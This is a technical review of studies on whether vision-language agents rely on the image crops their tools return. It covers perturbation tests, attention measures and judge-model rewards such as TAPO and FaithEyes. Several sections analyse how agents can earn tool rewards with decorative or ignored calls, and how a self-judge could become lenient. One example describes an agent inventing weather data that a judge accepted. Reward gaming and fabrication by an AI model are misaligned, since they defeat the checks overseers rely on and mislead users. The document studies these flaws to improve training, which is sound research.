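Hou and colleagues ran this test on V* with CodeV and two earlier agents. They altered every image that a tool returned by masking it, replacing it with random noise, replacing it with a crop from a different part of the picture, or removing it. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent's behavior changed.

| Agent | Tool output | Reasoning changed | Next action changed | Answer changed |
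|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | masked | 85.9 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| CodeV | noise | 90.1 | 50.8 | 8.0 |
| CodeV | other crop | 82.7 | 44.5 | 8.9 |
| CodeV | removed | 79.2 | 24.1 | 8.4 |
| PixelReasoner | masked | 39.7 | 18.3 | 2.1 |
| PixelReasoner | noise | 28.7 | 17.3 | 2.1 |
| PixelReasoner | other crop | 28.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| PixelReasoner | removed | 16.8 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| DeepEyes | masked | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
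| DeepEyes | noise | 2.6 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| DeepEyes | other crop | 5.2 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| DeepEyes | removed | 6.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 |

DeepEyes changed its reasoning on only 2.6 percent of questions when its tool returned pure noise, and it never changed its next action. An agent that examined its crops would surely have reacted. CodeV did react, often by cropping again.

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV "genuinely relies on tool outputs". This fairly describes its reasoning and next actions, but the evidence that its answers depend on tool outputs is much weaker. Under every perturbation, more than 90 percent of the answers stayed the same. CodeV's lead over DeepEyes is also small. With masking, it is 4.4 percentage points, or about eight of the 191 questions in V*. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so the lead could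 easily be due to chance.

The changes in reasoning are also weaker evidence than they seem that answers depend on tool outputs. An agent that describes whatever it receives will describe slippers and a gray rectangle differently, even if the description has no effect on its answer. Hou and colleagues examined individual attempts and found that CodeV often responded to a perturbation by reasoning in text or answering directly, and so reached the same answer.

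This fallback is possible because the original picture stays in the agent's context. CodeV may have read the answer from the crop even though it could also have read it from the full picture, or the crop may have contributed nothing. The test doesn't distinguish between these cases. A better test would blur the slippers in the original picture and leave the crop intact. If the agent still answered "blue", it would have to be getting the color from the crop or guessing.

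### Would the answer have changed anyway?

Language models usually sample their words at random, so two identical runs can produce different answers. A perturbation test therefore needs a control, in which the researchers rerun the agent with its tool outputs unchanged.

Suppose an agent answers 200 questions with two options each. On 150 of them, it always gives the same answer, whether the crop is intact or masked. On the other 50, it picks the right option 80 percent of the time with an intact crop and 60 percent with a masked one.

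- An intact run and a masked run disagree on each of these 50 questions with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. That makes 22 changed answers, or 11 percent of the 200.
- Two intact runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. That makes 16 changed answers, or 8 percent.

Masking doesn't explain all of the 11 percent, because 8 percent of answers change without it. Subtracting this control leaves 3 points, but that is too low, since the agent lost 10 correct answers, or 5 percent, to masking. It's better to run each question many times with and without masking and compare how often each answer appears.

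Hou and colleagues describe no such control, so some of CodeV's 9.6 percent may be due to chance, though probably not much. With ordinary random sampling, DeepEyes would have varied its wording on far more than 3 to 6 percent of questions, so its runs must have been nearly repeatable. If CodeV ran with the same settings, the perturbed images caused most of its changed answers.

### Mistakes in the text and mistakes in the crop

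Liu and colleagues limited sampling noise by setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next word. They first replaced the agent's crops with crops of the wrong place, leaving its written reasoning unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the original crops and had GPT-4o insert a single mistake into the reasoning, such as a wrong color from among the answer options. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy in percentage points. Its last row is an agent they trained themselves.

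| Agent | V*, text | V*, crop | HR-Bench 4K, text | HR-Bench 4K, crop | HR-Bench 8K, text | HR-Bench 8K, crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | −13.25 | −0.75 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| PixelReasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | −4.51 | −0.14 | −3.16 | −0.55 |
| Liu and colleagues' agent | −17.80 | −3.66 | −17.80 | −0.63 | −16.88 | −1.66 |

For DeepEyes and PixelReasoner, all of the text effects in the table are statistically significant and none of the crop effects are. Liu and colleagues conclude that these agents largely ignore their visual evidence.

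However, the two interventions aren't equally strong. Writing "the slippers are red" into an agent's reasoning nearly gives it a wrong answer, whereas a crop of open water only fails to show the right one. A crop edited to show red slippers would be a fairer comparison. Keeping the text fixed also makes the answer less likely to change, because if the agent wrote "the slippers are blue" after seeing the real crop, that sentence remains when the crop is replaced. The small crop effects are still informative, but we can learn little from comparing their size with that of the text effects.

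The changes are also very small in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions whose answers changed between right and wrong, so one can calculate how many answers changed in each direction using the p-value and the change in accuracy. DeepEyes's drop of 1.05 points on V*, with a p-value of 0.6875, means that four answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right.

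Their training method, called Sufficient-Component Cause Model learning or SCCM, rewards crops that contain enough information to answer the question and not much else:

R = R_acc + R_format + 0.5 · r_s · r_m

Here r_s is 1 if a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor r_m is the average number of image tokens across the group's attempts divided by the number in this attempt, capped at 2. An attempt with sufficient crops therefore earns an extra 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1 if they are half the average size, and 0.25 if they are twice the average size. When Liu and colleagues left out r_m, the agent learned to "crop" the entire picture, and did so twice per question.

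With both factors, the crops became much more informative. On V*, GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops alone in 75.9 percent of the attempts that included a crop, compared with 59.4 percent for DeepEyes and 41.0 percent for PixelReasoner. Human annotators produced similar figures (71.7, 56.5 and 43.7 percent) and agreed with GPT-4o on about 91 percent of individual verdicts. The agent's accuracy was slightly higher than DeepEyes's on V* (91.1 versus 89.0 percent) but lower on HR-Bench 4K (72.5 versus 76.3 percent).

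There is much less evidence that the agent's answers came to depend on these better crops. On V*, replacing the crops with wrong ones made seven correct answers wrong and no wrong answers correct. For PixelReasoner, whose training pipeline Liu and colleagues built on, the figures were four and one. Replacing the crops with noise or masks on V* had a smaller effect on Liu and colleagues' agent, and it was no longer significant. So SCCM greatly improved how well the crops support an answer, and perhaps slightly increased the agent's reliance on them. This isn't surprising, since the agent can earn the reward without using the crops itself, as long as another model can answer from them.

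### When a bad crop is worse than no crop

Some agents react strongly to altered crops, but this doesn't mean they normally get their answers from crops. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind FaithEyes, tested six agents in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. They replaced every crop with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture, which looks more natural than noise or a blank rectangle. They also had each agent's model answer directly, with a prompt that didn't mention tools. The table gives accuracy on V* in percent, and the share of attempts with wrong crops in which the agent reached its tool-call limit.

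| Agent | Normal tool use | No tool | Wrong crops | Reached call limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 83.2 | 80.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| PixelReasoner | 84.8 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 | 82.0 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 | 84.2 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 | 82.3 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

Mini-o3's accuracy fell 64 points when its tool returned the wrong crops, but only 5.5 points when the tool was removed. One reason is that Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models often detected that a crop didn't match their request and kept requesting another until they ran out of calls. When Wang, Peng and colleagues forced an answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal, so running out of calls explains only part of the drop.

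The 64-point drop therefore mostly measures the damage a broken tool can do, while a working tool contributes closer to the 5.5 points. The drop does show that Mini-o3 uses its crops, since an agent that ignored them would have been largely unaffected, as DeepEyes was.

The choice of perturbation also matters in the CodeV experiment. PixelReasoner changed its next action on 18.3 percent of questions when it received masked crops, but on only 2.6 percent when it received no crops. It lost the evidence in both cases, so most of the reaction to masking must have been to the odd-looking image. Using several perturbations, as both Hou and colleagues and Liu and colleagues did, reveals this kind of effect.

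### Cropping when the answer is already clear

A perturbation may also change nothing because the agent had enough information without the tool. Wang, Peng and colleagues examined this by measuring how each individual call changes the agent's leaning toward the correct answer. They interrupt the agent just before a call, make it answer, and read off the probability of each option. Their measure is the gap

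g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

They measure the gap again after the call, once with the real crop and once with a crop from elsewhere in the picture. The visual evidence gain is the gap with the real crop minus the gap with the wrong one. Suppose the gap for "blue" is 0.3 before the call, 0.9 after the real crop and 0.5 after the wrong one. The real crop raised the gap by 0.6, but the wrong crop also raised it by 0.2, so the visual evidence gain is 0.4. Because the method uses probabilities directly, it can detect shifts too small to change the answer.

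On V*, a tool call by DeepEyes raised the gap by an average of 0.412 with the real crop and 0.359 with the wrong one, so about 87 percent of the increase did not depend on what the crop showed. This may be because calling a tool makes the agent more confident in the answer it already favored, or because DeepEyes crops before nearly every answer and does badly when interrupted before cropping. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increase was 0.200 with the real crop and 0.001 with the wrong one, so almost all of it depended on the crop's content.

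Qwen3-VL-8B also made many calls that it didn't need. In 64 percent of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95 before the call, and the crop added practically nothing. In the other 36 percent, the average visual evidence gain was 0.55. This agent uses its crops when the full picture isn't enough for a confident answer, but averaging over all calls makes the effect look modest. DeepEyes gained only 0.10 even on calls where the gap was below 0.95 and the crop could have helped, so unneeded calls don't explain its small average gain.

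A model may not need its tool if it remembers an answer, just as it may not if it can see the full picture clearly. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested vision-language models on classic visual illusions and found that many gave the same response after the image had changed, which the paper attributes partly to memorized templates. If a model answers from memory even when the main image contradicts it, corrupting a crop is unlikely to change its answer. A perturbation test is most informative on questions that the model can't answer without its tool. On other questions, careful and careless agents would both be expected to keep the same answer.

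Wang, Peng and colleagues also sorted whole attempts by whether the agent called its tool, whether the returned crops affected its answer, and whether its calls were well planned. Most of the accuracy gained from having a tool came from a minority of attempts in which the agent planned its calls sensibly and used the results. They hypothesize that rewarding only final answers causes the other kinds of attempt.

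### A better tool user or a better model?

An agent trained to use tools usually scores higher than the model it started from. Some of that gain may come from the tool and some from the model having become better at answering without it. If we test the trained agent both with and without its tool, we can write

total gain = (trained without tool − base model) + (trained with tool − trained without tool)

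The first bracket is the intrinsic gain, and the second is the tool-induced gain. The table applies this decomposition to three agents that share the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The agents' scores come from Wang, Peng and colleagues. The base model's scores, 75.0 percent on V* and 63.6 percent on HR-Bench 8K, come from Hou and colleagues. The table's figures are in percentage points.

| Agent | V*, intrinsic | V*, tool-induced | HR-Bench 8K, intrinsic | HR-Bench 8K, tool-induced |
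|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 8.3 | 0.0 | 9.0 | −0.6 |
| PixelReasoner | 6.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Thyme | 5.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The intrinsic figures are rough because the base scores come from a different group's tests. Zheng and colleagues reported a base score of 71.2 percent on V*, which would make each agent's intrinsic gain there 3.8 points larger. The tool-induced figures don't have this problem, since the same group measured both scores.

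On V*, most of the gain is intrinsic for all three agents. On HR-Bench 8K, which has larger pictures, the tool accounts for about half of Thyme's gain and nearly all of PixelReasoner's. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) cites a statistical analysis called MED that attributes more than 70 percent of the gains to intrinsic reasoning. Such a percentage depends heavily on which agents and benchmarks it covers.

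The tool may still contribute to intrinsic gains. Practice with crops could teach a model what to look for in the full picture, so that it would need the tool during training but not afterwards. Zheng and colleagues' text-only training is evidence against this on V*, where it produced nearly all of the improvement, but it produced none on HR-Bench 8K.

Yang, Zhu and Huang (2026) make the broadest claim of this kind in *Your VLM May Not Be Thinking with Interleaved Images*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that current vision-language models seldom think with the images their tools return, and that the gains come mainly from fine-tuning, which improves the text the models generate. According to Wang and colleagues' summary in their FaithEyes paper, the main evidence is that models do almost as well without the returned images. Yang, Zhu and Huang ask researchers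 to include simple tests of whether the images are necessary, and call for new benchmarks and more informative visual tools.

*Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026) reproduces the position paper's results table but interprets it more cautiously, concluding only that additional images are not always necessary. Removing the images usually made little difference and sometimes slightly raised the score, but PixelReasoner got noticeably worse on V* and HR-Bench 8K. The cautious conclusion fits the evidence better, especially given how much Qwen3-VL-8B gained from its crops when it was unsure.

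If the images often don't matter, the calls might still help by making the agent write down where to look. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* describes tool calls as text scaffolds and tests this idea during training. It trains two versions of an agent that differ only in whether the tool returns real images or a line of text saying that the image output was skipped. The version with real images stopped using its tool by step 300 and never resumed. This is further evidence that an agent can do without returned images, but it complicates the comparison because the usefulness of the images can't be measured once the agent stops calling the tool.

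These results all concern cropping, which only enlarges part of the original picture, and a tool that adds new content may matter more. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a tool that generates new images to help it reason, then replaces it with one that returns the input image unchanged, keeping the prompts, code interpreter and other image functions the same. Accuracy fell on all six tasks, including from 89.0 to 77.5 percent on tracing paths and from 42.3 to 36.5 percent on completing puzzles. Gemini is a much stronger model than the 7-billion-parameter agents, so the tool may not explain all of the difference between their results.

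### What attention can show

Some researchers look inside the model instead of altering its inputs. When a language model generates a word, its attention mechanism weights each earlier part of the context, which affects how much that part contributes to the computation. If an image crop gets very little weight while the model generates the answer, the agent may have ignored it.

Wang and colleagues used this approach to study how FaithEyes responds to its own verdicts on its crops. They replayed attempts that had ended in a correct answer, with and without the verdicts, and estimated the attention from the answer to each part of the context. The table gives the scores on V*, which are meaningful only relative to one another.

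| Part of the context | Without verdicts | With verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 138.4 | 132.3 |
| Question | 841.4 | 781.8 |
| Helpful crops | 54.1 | 58.4 |
| Unhelpful crops | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| Written reasoning | 864.1 | 911.4 |
| Verdict | 0.0 | 133.7 |

Helpful crops received about five times as much attention as unhelpful ones even without verdicts, and adding verdicts widened the difference. The same shift occurred on both versions of HR-Bench. Wang and colleagues added and removed the verdicts themselves, so this is good evidence that verdicts redirect attention.

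They did not test whether the redirected attention changed any answers, and they acknowledge that attention is only a correlational proxy for reliance. An agent may attend to a crop that repeats what it can already see in the full picture, so the crop can get a high score without affecting the answer.

A low score can also mislead. Suppose the agent reads the color from the crop, writes "the slippers are blue", and then bases its answer on that sentence. The crop determined the answer, but much of the influence is attributed to the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues trace attention back through the model's last four layers, which captures some indirect influence. This technique can't capture the crop's influence on the choice of the word "blue", because the model chose that word before it began its answer. The written reasoning received about 16 times as much attention as the helpful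 crops, and some of that reasoning presumably describes them.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* combines attention measurements with an intervention called VisualSwap, which replaces the input picture when a model says it is looking at it again. Models often failed to detect the swap, and those trained to reason at length were almost three times as vulnerable as their standard counterparts. When a user told the model to look again, its attention to the picture rose substantially and its answers again followed what the picture showed. Attention did not rise when the model wrote the same kind of reminder to itself. The swap shows that the model wasn't using the new picture, and the attention scores offer a possible explanation. The same combination would work for crops if researchers swapped them when an agent said it was reading them.

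## Rewarding tool steps with a judge model

A reward can distinguish a good crop from a bad one only if it depends on what happens at the tool step, and several groups use a judge model to supply such a reward. Some judges receive only the question and the tool output, while others receive the agent's reasoning or its whole sequence of calls. The judge's input largely determines which decorative calls still earn reward.

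### Tool-Aware Policy Optimization

Hou and colleagues trained CodeV with Tool-Aware Policy Optimization (TAPO), which adds a tool reward to GRPO. Whenever the agent runs a piece of code, a judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, receives the question and the output, but not the code or the agent's reasoning, and scores whether the output offers useful evidence. TAPO averages the scores within an attempt and adds the result to the accuracy reward:

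R(τ) = λ_acc · r_acc(τ) + λ_tool · r_tool(τ)

The weight λ_tool is smaller than λ_acc, so a correct answer counts for more than a good crop.

Because the tool score is averaged over calls, an agent can't earn more reward simply by making more calls. One on-target crop gives a tool score of 1, and a second can't raise it. If the first crop misses and scores 0, an on-target second crop raises the average to 0.5, so the agent still has a reason to try again. The incentive to crop again is weaker when a question involves two objects, because a crop of one already scores 1 and only the accuracy reward encourages the agent to find the other.

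Clear misuse, such as invalid coordinates, repeated crops that change nothing and avoidable program errors, gets a negative score. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) also pairs a judge with a program that checks each tool call and scores it either 0 or −1, so an agent can't build up reward by passing the checks.

Some tasks, such as captioning, may not require the agent to find anything small. For these, Hou and colleagues keep the tool reward close to zero, apart from the penalties, so that the agent doesn't learn to make unnecessary calls. The exemption seems to depend on the type of task, not the individual question, so the agent could still earn a reward for cropping on a visual search question it could answer from the full picture.

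### The four attempts with a judged crop

Hou and colleagues don't publish the two weights. Suppose that the accuracy weight is 1 and the tool weight is 0.3, and that the judge gives 1 to an on-target crop and 0 to an off-target one. The invented group of four attempts then looks like this:

| Trajectory | Crop | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
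| A | on target | correct | 1.3 | +0.4 | +0.25 |
| B | off target | correct | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| C | on target | wrong | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.75 |
| D | none | correct | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.25 |

The mean reward is 0.9. B no longer gets the bonus that a correctness-gated reward gave it, so its reward is no higher than that of D, which didn't crop. But B's advantage is still positive because its answer was correct, so training on this group makes the off-target crop more likely.

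Over many groups, how B compares with A matters more. In an earlier example, on-target crops led to correct answers 90 percent of the time and off-target crops 85 percent, an expected lead of only 0.05 in advantage. The tool reward raises that lead to 0.35. It also lets the agent learn from groups in which every answer is correct. If two attempts in such a group have on-target crops and two have off-target crops, their advantages are +0.15 and −0.15 respectively, whereas with an accuracy reward alone they would all be zero.

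The example probably makes TAPO look better than it is in one respect. The judge prompt that Hou and colleagues print gives a score of 1 for a clear match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. If training used these scores unchanged, B would earn 1.075. Its advantage would be about +0.16, compared with +0.08 for D, so training would favor an off-target crop over no crop. Any crop that the judge scores would earn at least a quarter of the full tool reward.

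TAPO also assigns credit less precisely than the phrase "step-level rewards" suggests. The judge scores each step, but the advantage depends on the attempt's total reward and applies to every token in the attempt. If an agent crops open water, then crops the slippers and answers correctly, training reinforces both crops equally. The agent can learn that the first crop was a mistake only through comparisons with other attempts.

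### What the tool reward changed in CodeV

Hou and colleagues compared several ways of training the same base model. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 49.7 | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning | 52.9 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 47.7 | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then accuracy reward | 51.2 | 67.5 |
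| The same, plus a consistency reward | 50.4 | 67.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then TAPO with GPT-5-nano as judge | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then TAPO with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge | 54.2 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning on examples of tool use made the model use tools more but perform slightly worse on average. Reinforcement learning more than reversed this decline. A consistency reward, which typically checks that the answer follows from the written reasoning, had little effect. TAPO scored 3.0 points higher than the accuracy reward on reasoning and 2.2 points higher on perception.

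Better crops probably don't explain the reasoning gain. Two of the six reasoning scores, MMMU and MathVision, account for 72 percent of it. Accuracy rose from 52.8 to 59.3 percent on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, and from 27.3 to 33.6 percent on MathVision, a mathematics benchmark. Few of these questions depend on finding a small object in a large photograph. The version trained without fine-tuning, which had almost stopped using tools, also scored 59.3 percent on MMMU. On V*, where cropping should matter most, TAPO added 2.1 points, or about four questions.

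The comparison of judges is also unclear. The version that used Qwen2.5-VL-32B as its judge scored 1.8 points higher on reasoning on average, but nearly all of that difference comes from MathVision, where the two versions scored 33.6 and 23.7 percent. On the other five scores, they average 58.3 and 58.2.

These comparisons also cover only accuracy. Hou and colleagues don't report how often the accuracy-only version cropped the right place, so they don't show how much of CodeV's improvement in relevance is due to TAPO. The fine-tuning examples may account for some of it, because they already contained tight, well-placed crops.

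### FaithEyes: an agent that judges its own crops

Wang and colleagues used a judge's verdicts as feedback as well as reward. They first tested the feedback alone on two existing agents, Thyme and DeepEyes. Qwen3-VL-235B judged the agents' crops, and its verdicts were added to their context without retraining them. Thyme improved on all six benchmarks, for example from 82.7 to 85.8 percent on V*. DeepEyes improved on four but fell from 70.4 to 68.1 percent on HR-Bench 8K. Wang and colleagues concluded that an agent has to learn to use verdicts.

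In FaithEyes, the same model plays both roles. As the main agent, it writes code and answers the question. Under a second prompt, it judges each image that the code produces, seeing the question and the image but not the code or reasoning. Its verdict says whether the image is helpful and why, and the main agent receives this before continuing. The tool reward is the share of calls that ran and helped:

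r_tool = 1 − (n_fail + n_unhelpful) / n_tool

If an agent makes three calls, of which one crashes, one misses and one helps, r_tool is 1/3. With a weight of 0.2, this adds about 0.07 to the reward, whether or not the answer is correct.

The judge's standard is stricter than TAPO's. Its prompt requires the key information needed to answer, so a crop of the woman without the mailbox should fail. The judge learned this standard from labels that Wang and colleagues assigned by position. In fine-tuning examples with one call, they labeled the image helpful; in those with two, they labeled the first image unhelpful and the second helpful. Qwen3-VL-235B then wrote an explanation to fit each label, with instructions to cite imprecise cropping if an "unhelpful" image did contain the target. This method produces a lot of training data with little effort, but some of the first crops may have been usable.

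The explanations can also give away the answer. One example in the judge's prompt concerns the color of a shirt, and its explanation includes the detail that a white shirt is clearly visible. A main agent that receives this text doesn't need to look at the crop. Its answer would still depend on a tool step in some sense, but through the judge's description instead of the image.

### Does reinforcement learning change the judge?

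The same model makes and judges the crops, so training could in principle make it a more lenient judge, which would raise the reward without improving the crops. Wang and colleagues exclude the verdicts from the training loss and treat them as feedback from the environment, so reinforcement learning never directly reinforces the words "helpful" or "unhelpful".

However, the two roles share the same weights, and Wang and colleagues don't describe a frozen copy of the judge. They justify the exclusion by saying that tool observations don't depend on the policy, but their notation defines the judge as the policy under a different prompt. If training uses the current model for both roles, every update to the main agent can also change the judge as a side effect, and could make it stricter, more lenient or less consistent.

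The share of calls judged helpful rose during training, possibly in part because the judge became more lenient. That can't be the whole explanation, because a separate model also found many more on-target crops from the finished agent than from versions trained without parts of the method. To measure any drift in the judge, one could have it rate the same few hundred saved crops before and after reinforcement learning.

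Self-judging has a practical advantage, since the finished agent needs no second model. Wang and colleagues also say that training this way takes less compute than training CodeV. The published totals don't obviously support this, since reinforcement learning took about 1,361 GPU-hours for FaithEyes and 288 for CodeV. But the two groups used different hardware and numbers of attempts, and CodeV's total may not include the computers that ran its judge.

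### Verdicts and rewards work better together

Wang and colleagues trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter agent without verdicts in the context, without scaling the tool reward by the share of helpful calls, and with neither. Without the scaling, the agent presumably gets a flat bonus for using a tool. The table gives average accuracy on the three perception benchmarks and, among correct answers with images, the share that had an on-target crop. All figures are percentages, and the shares are calculated without discarding bad images.

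| Version | Accuracy | On target, V* | On target, HR-Bench 4K | On target, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| No verdicts in context | 77.8 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| No reward scaling | 78.1 | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Neither | 76.1 | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 |
| Full method, Qwen3-VL-235B as judge | 79.7 | 88.3 | 78.6 | 56.2 |

With verdicts in the context, scaling the reward raised the share of on-target crops on HR-Bench 8K from 9.8 to 53.1 percent. This is better evidence than CodeV's ablation that a judge-based reward improves cropping, because the comparison measures the crops directly and holds the evaluation fixed.

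The two parts also have a far larger effect together than separately. On HR-Bench 8K, scaling alone adds 11.1 points to the version with neither, and verdicts alone add 5.2. If these effects added up, the full method would reach about 21 percent instead of 53. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the reward gives the agent a reason to act on the verdicts, which it can use to decide when to crop again.

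Repeated cropping may not explain the whole difference, since FaithEyes averages only 0.8 calls per question on this benchmark. At that average, the agent can make many second attempts only if it often doesn't crop at all. The agent may also have become more selective about when to crop. Attempts without an image don't count toward the share, so an agent that crops only when the target is easy to find will score higher. Call counts for each ablated version would help test this.

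Replacing the agent's own judgment with that of Qwen3-VL-235B made little difference by comparison (last row). On these benchmarks, a better judge seems to matter less than having verdicts and a scaled reward at all.

### Letting the judge read the reasoning

The judges in TAPO and FaithEyes can't tell whether the agent noticed what its crop showed. In *Making Every Tool Call Count*, Long, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the judge the agent's reasoning from before and after each tool call. Their agent can crop pictures, search for similar images and search for text.

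Before reinforcement learning, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a path of necessary steps for each training question. Each step consists of a goal, a tool and the information to extract. For the slippers, the goal might be to inspect them, the tool would be the cropping program and the information would be that they are blue. During training, a frozen judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, makes two yes-or-no decisions about each call:

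- Do the reasoning before the call and the call itself aim at one of the goals?
- Does the reasoning after the call contain the information for that goal?

The reward increases with the number of goals pursued and pieces of information extracted. It decreases with calls that match no goal or pursue the same goal again.

The second check catches an agent that crops the slippers correctly but calls them black, while TAPO gives that crop full marks. But the reasoning-based checks can miss a bad crop, because as Long and colleagues define them, neither depends on the returned image. Suppose an agent writes that it will zoom in on the slippers, crops open water by mistake, and then writes "the slippers are blue" after reading the color from the full picture. It could pass both checks because it stated the right goal, used the right tool and wrote down the right information. TAPO's judge could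 catch the mistake because it sees the crop.

In Long and colleagues' ablation, the reward mainly changed how many calls the agent made. An agent rewarded only for its answers averaged 69.63 percent and made 3.11 calls per question. With the full reward, it averaged 69.69 percent and made 1.55 calls. Long and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't strict, because the answer-only version was trained on fewer questions. A third version rewarded calls that aimed at a goal, without checking for extracted information or repeated goals. It made 5.36 calls per question, and its accuracy on search benchmarks was 34.58 percent, compared with 59.44 percent for the full reward. Rewarding calls for aiming at a goal seems to work poorly without at least one of the other two checks.

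Long and colleagues also compared their automated judgments with human ones on 100 cases and found 97 percent agreement. These cases covered the judgments used for evaluation, which were whether answers were correct and whether tool calls were necessary. The comparison didn't directly cover the two decisions that determine the reward.

*AWPO* (2025) also rewards the reasoning of agents that call tools in text. It adjusts the weight of this reward during training to limit conflicts with the reward for results.

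### Judging whether any calls are missing

TAPO and FaithEyes score the calls an agent makes, so they don't directly penalize an agent for omitting one. Li, Hu and Wang (2025) focus mainly on such omissions in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*. They work on Tencent's WeChat, where most user questions have no reference answer. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Tool-use Rewards (RLTR), splits the agent into a planner that makes search and code calls and a separate model that writes the answer from what the planner collected.

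RLTR trains only the planner. A judge model scores the planner's sequence of tool calls 1 if it is complete and 0 if not, and RLTR averages several of these scores. Rules subtract reward for repeated calls and tool errors, and a badly formatted attempt gets −1.

In one of their examples, the agent was asked for the temperature difference between Beijing and Shanghai. It searched for Beijing's weather, invented a range of 24 to 32°C for Shanghai and calculated a difference. A judge that assessed the final answer accepted it. The completeness judge rejected the attempt because the agent had never looked up Shanghai. A TAPO-style judge might have given this attempt full marks for tool use, since the agent's only search returned relevant weather data.

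RLTR improved answers as well as completeness. The clearest test uses 855 Chinese factual questions with known answers. Li and colleagues had removed any questions that DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B could answer without tools. With Qwen3-8B as the planner, the system answered 51.6 percent correctly, compared with 45.2 percent for an agent trained end to end on a judge's verdict about its final answer.

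The reward doesn't account for the whole 6.4-point gap, because the split system already led by 44.4 to 41.4 percent after fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The choice of algorithm also matters. The 6.4-point gap comes from training with Proximal Policy Optimization, and when Li and colleagues used GRPO with the completeness reward, the score was 47.4 percent.

They argue that completeness is easier to judge than correctness. To test this, they had people mark 925 answers as correct or incorrect and compared the marks with both kinds of verdict from Qwen3-235B. The completeness verdicts agreed with the people 74.59 percent of the time and the answer verdicts 65.30 percent. They also report F1 scores, which combine how many correct answers a judge approves with how many of its approvals are right. From the two measures together, one can work out the approximate counts:

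| Verdict | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | about 648 | about 42 |
| Final answer | 513 | 91 |

The completeness judge agreed with people more often because it approved more correct answers, but it rejected fewer than half as many wrong ones. At least 91 answers were wrong, so it approved more than half of the wrong answers. A judge that approved everything would have agreed with people at least 70 percent of the time. Some of these approvals may be fair, because the planner can collect everything needed and the other model can still write a wrong answer. Even so, the test doesn't show that completeness verdicts are good at catching bad attempts, which they must be to work as a training reward.

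Judge models in general may be too lenient toward tool steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested 20 language models against human labels for the individual steps of tool-using agents. The models tended to favor positive labels and had trouble recognizing neutral steps. Many decorative calls are neutral, since they neither help nor harm.

A completeness reward also gives an agent little reason to stop. The number of calls rose during RLTR's training, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the planner was gathering fuller information. But an extra call can only help a sequence look complete, unless it triggers a penalty. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes the same weakness in a rule-based reward that counts how many of the required steps an agent covers. The paper's solution is to deduct reward for calls beyond a budget based on the reference solution, but RLTR is meant to work without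 a reference sequence of calls.

### Relevant outputs that the agent can ignore

None of these judges checks whether the agent relied on the tool's output. In the four-attempt example, attempt A would still earn 1.3 if the agent had ignored its crop of the slippers and read their color from the full picture. TAPO encourages the agent to use a crop only through the accuracy reward, which has this effect only on questions where using the crop makes a correct answer more likely. The same is true of FaithEyes during reinforcement learning.

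Altering CodeV's crops changed fewer than 10 percent of its answers. In the FaithEyes ablation, the full method raised the share of on-target crops on HR-Bench 8K by 48.5 percentage points over a version without either of its two parts, but average perception accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. When the version without those parts cropped an image on HR-Bench 8K and answered correctly, it usually did so without an on-target crop.

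FaithEyes' written reasoning can't settle the question either. To prepare the fine-tuning data, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-235B add an opening sentence about the verdict to existing reasoning, such as a remark that the previous crop had missed the target, and left the rest unchanged. These examples teach the agent to mention verdicts, but they don't show reasoning that changed because of a verdict.

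An agent still needs on-target crops to use the tool well, since it can't properly base its answer on a picture of open water. Better crops also make the accuracy reward more useful, because an agent that usually crops the right place has more to gain from looking at the result.

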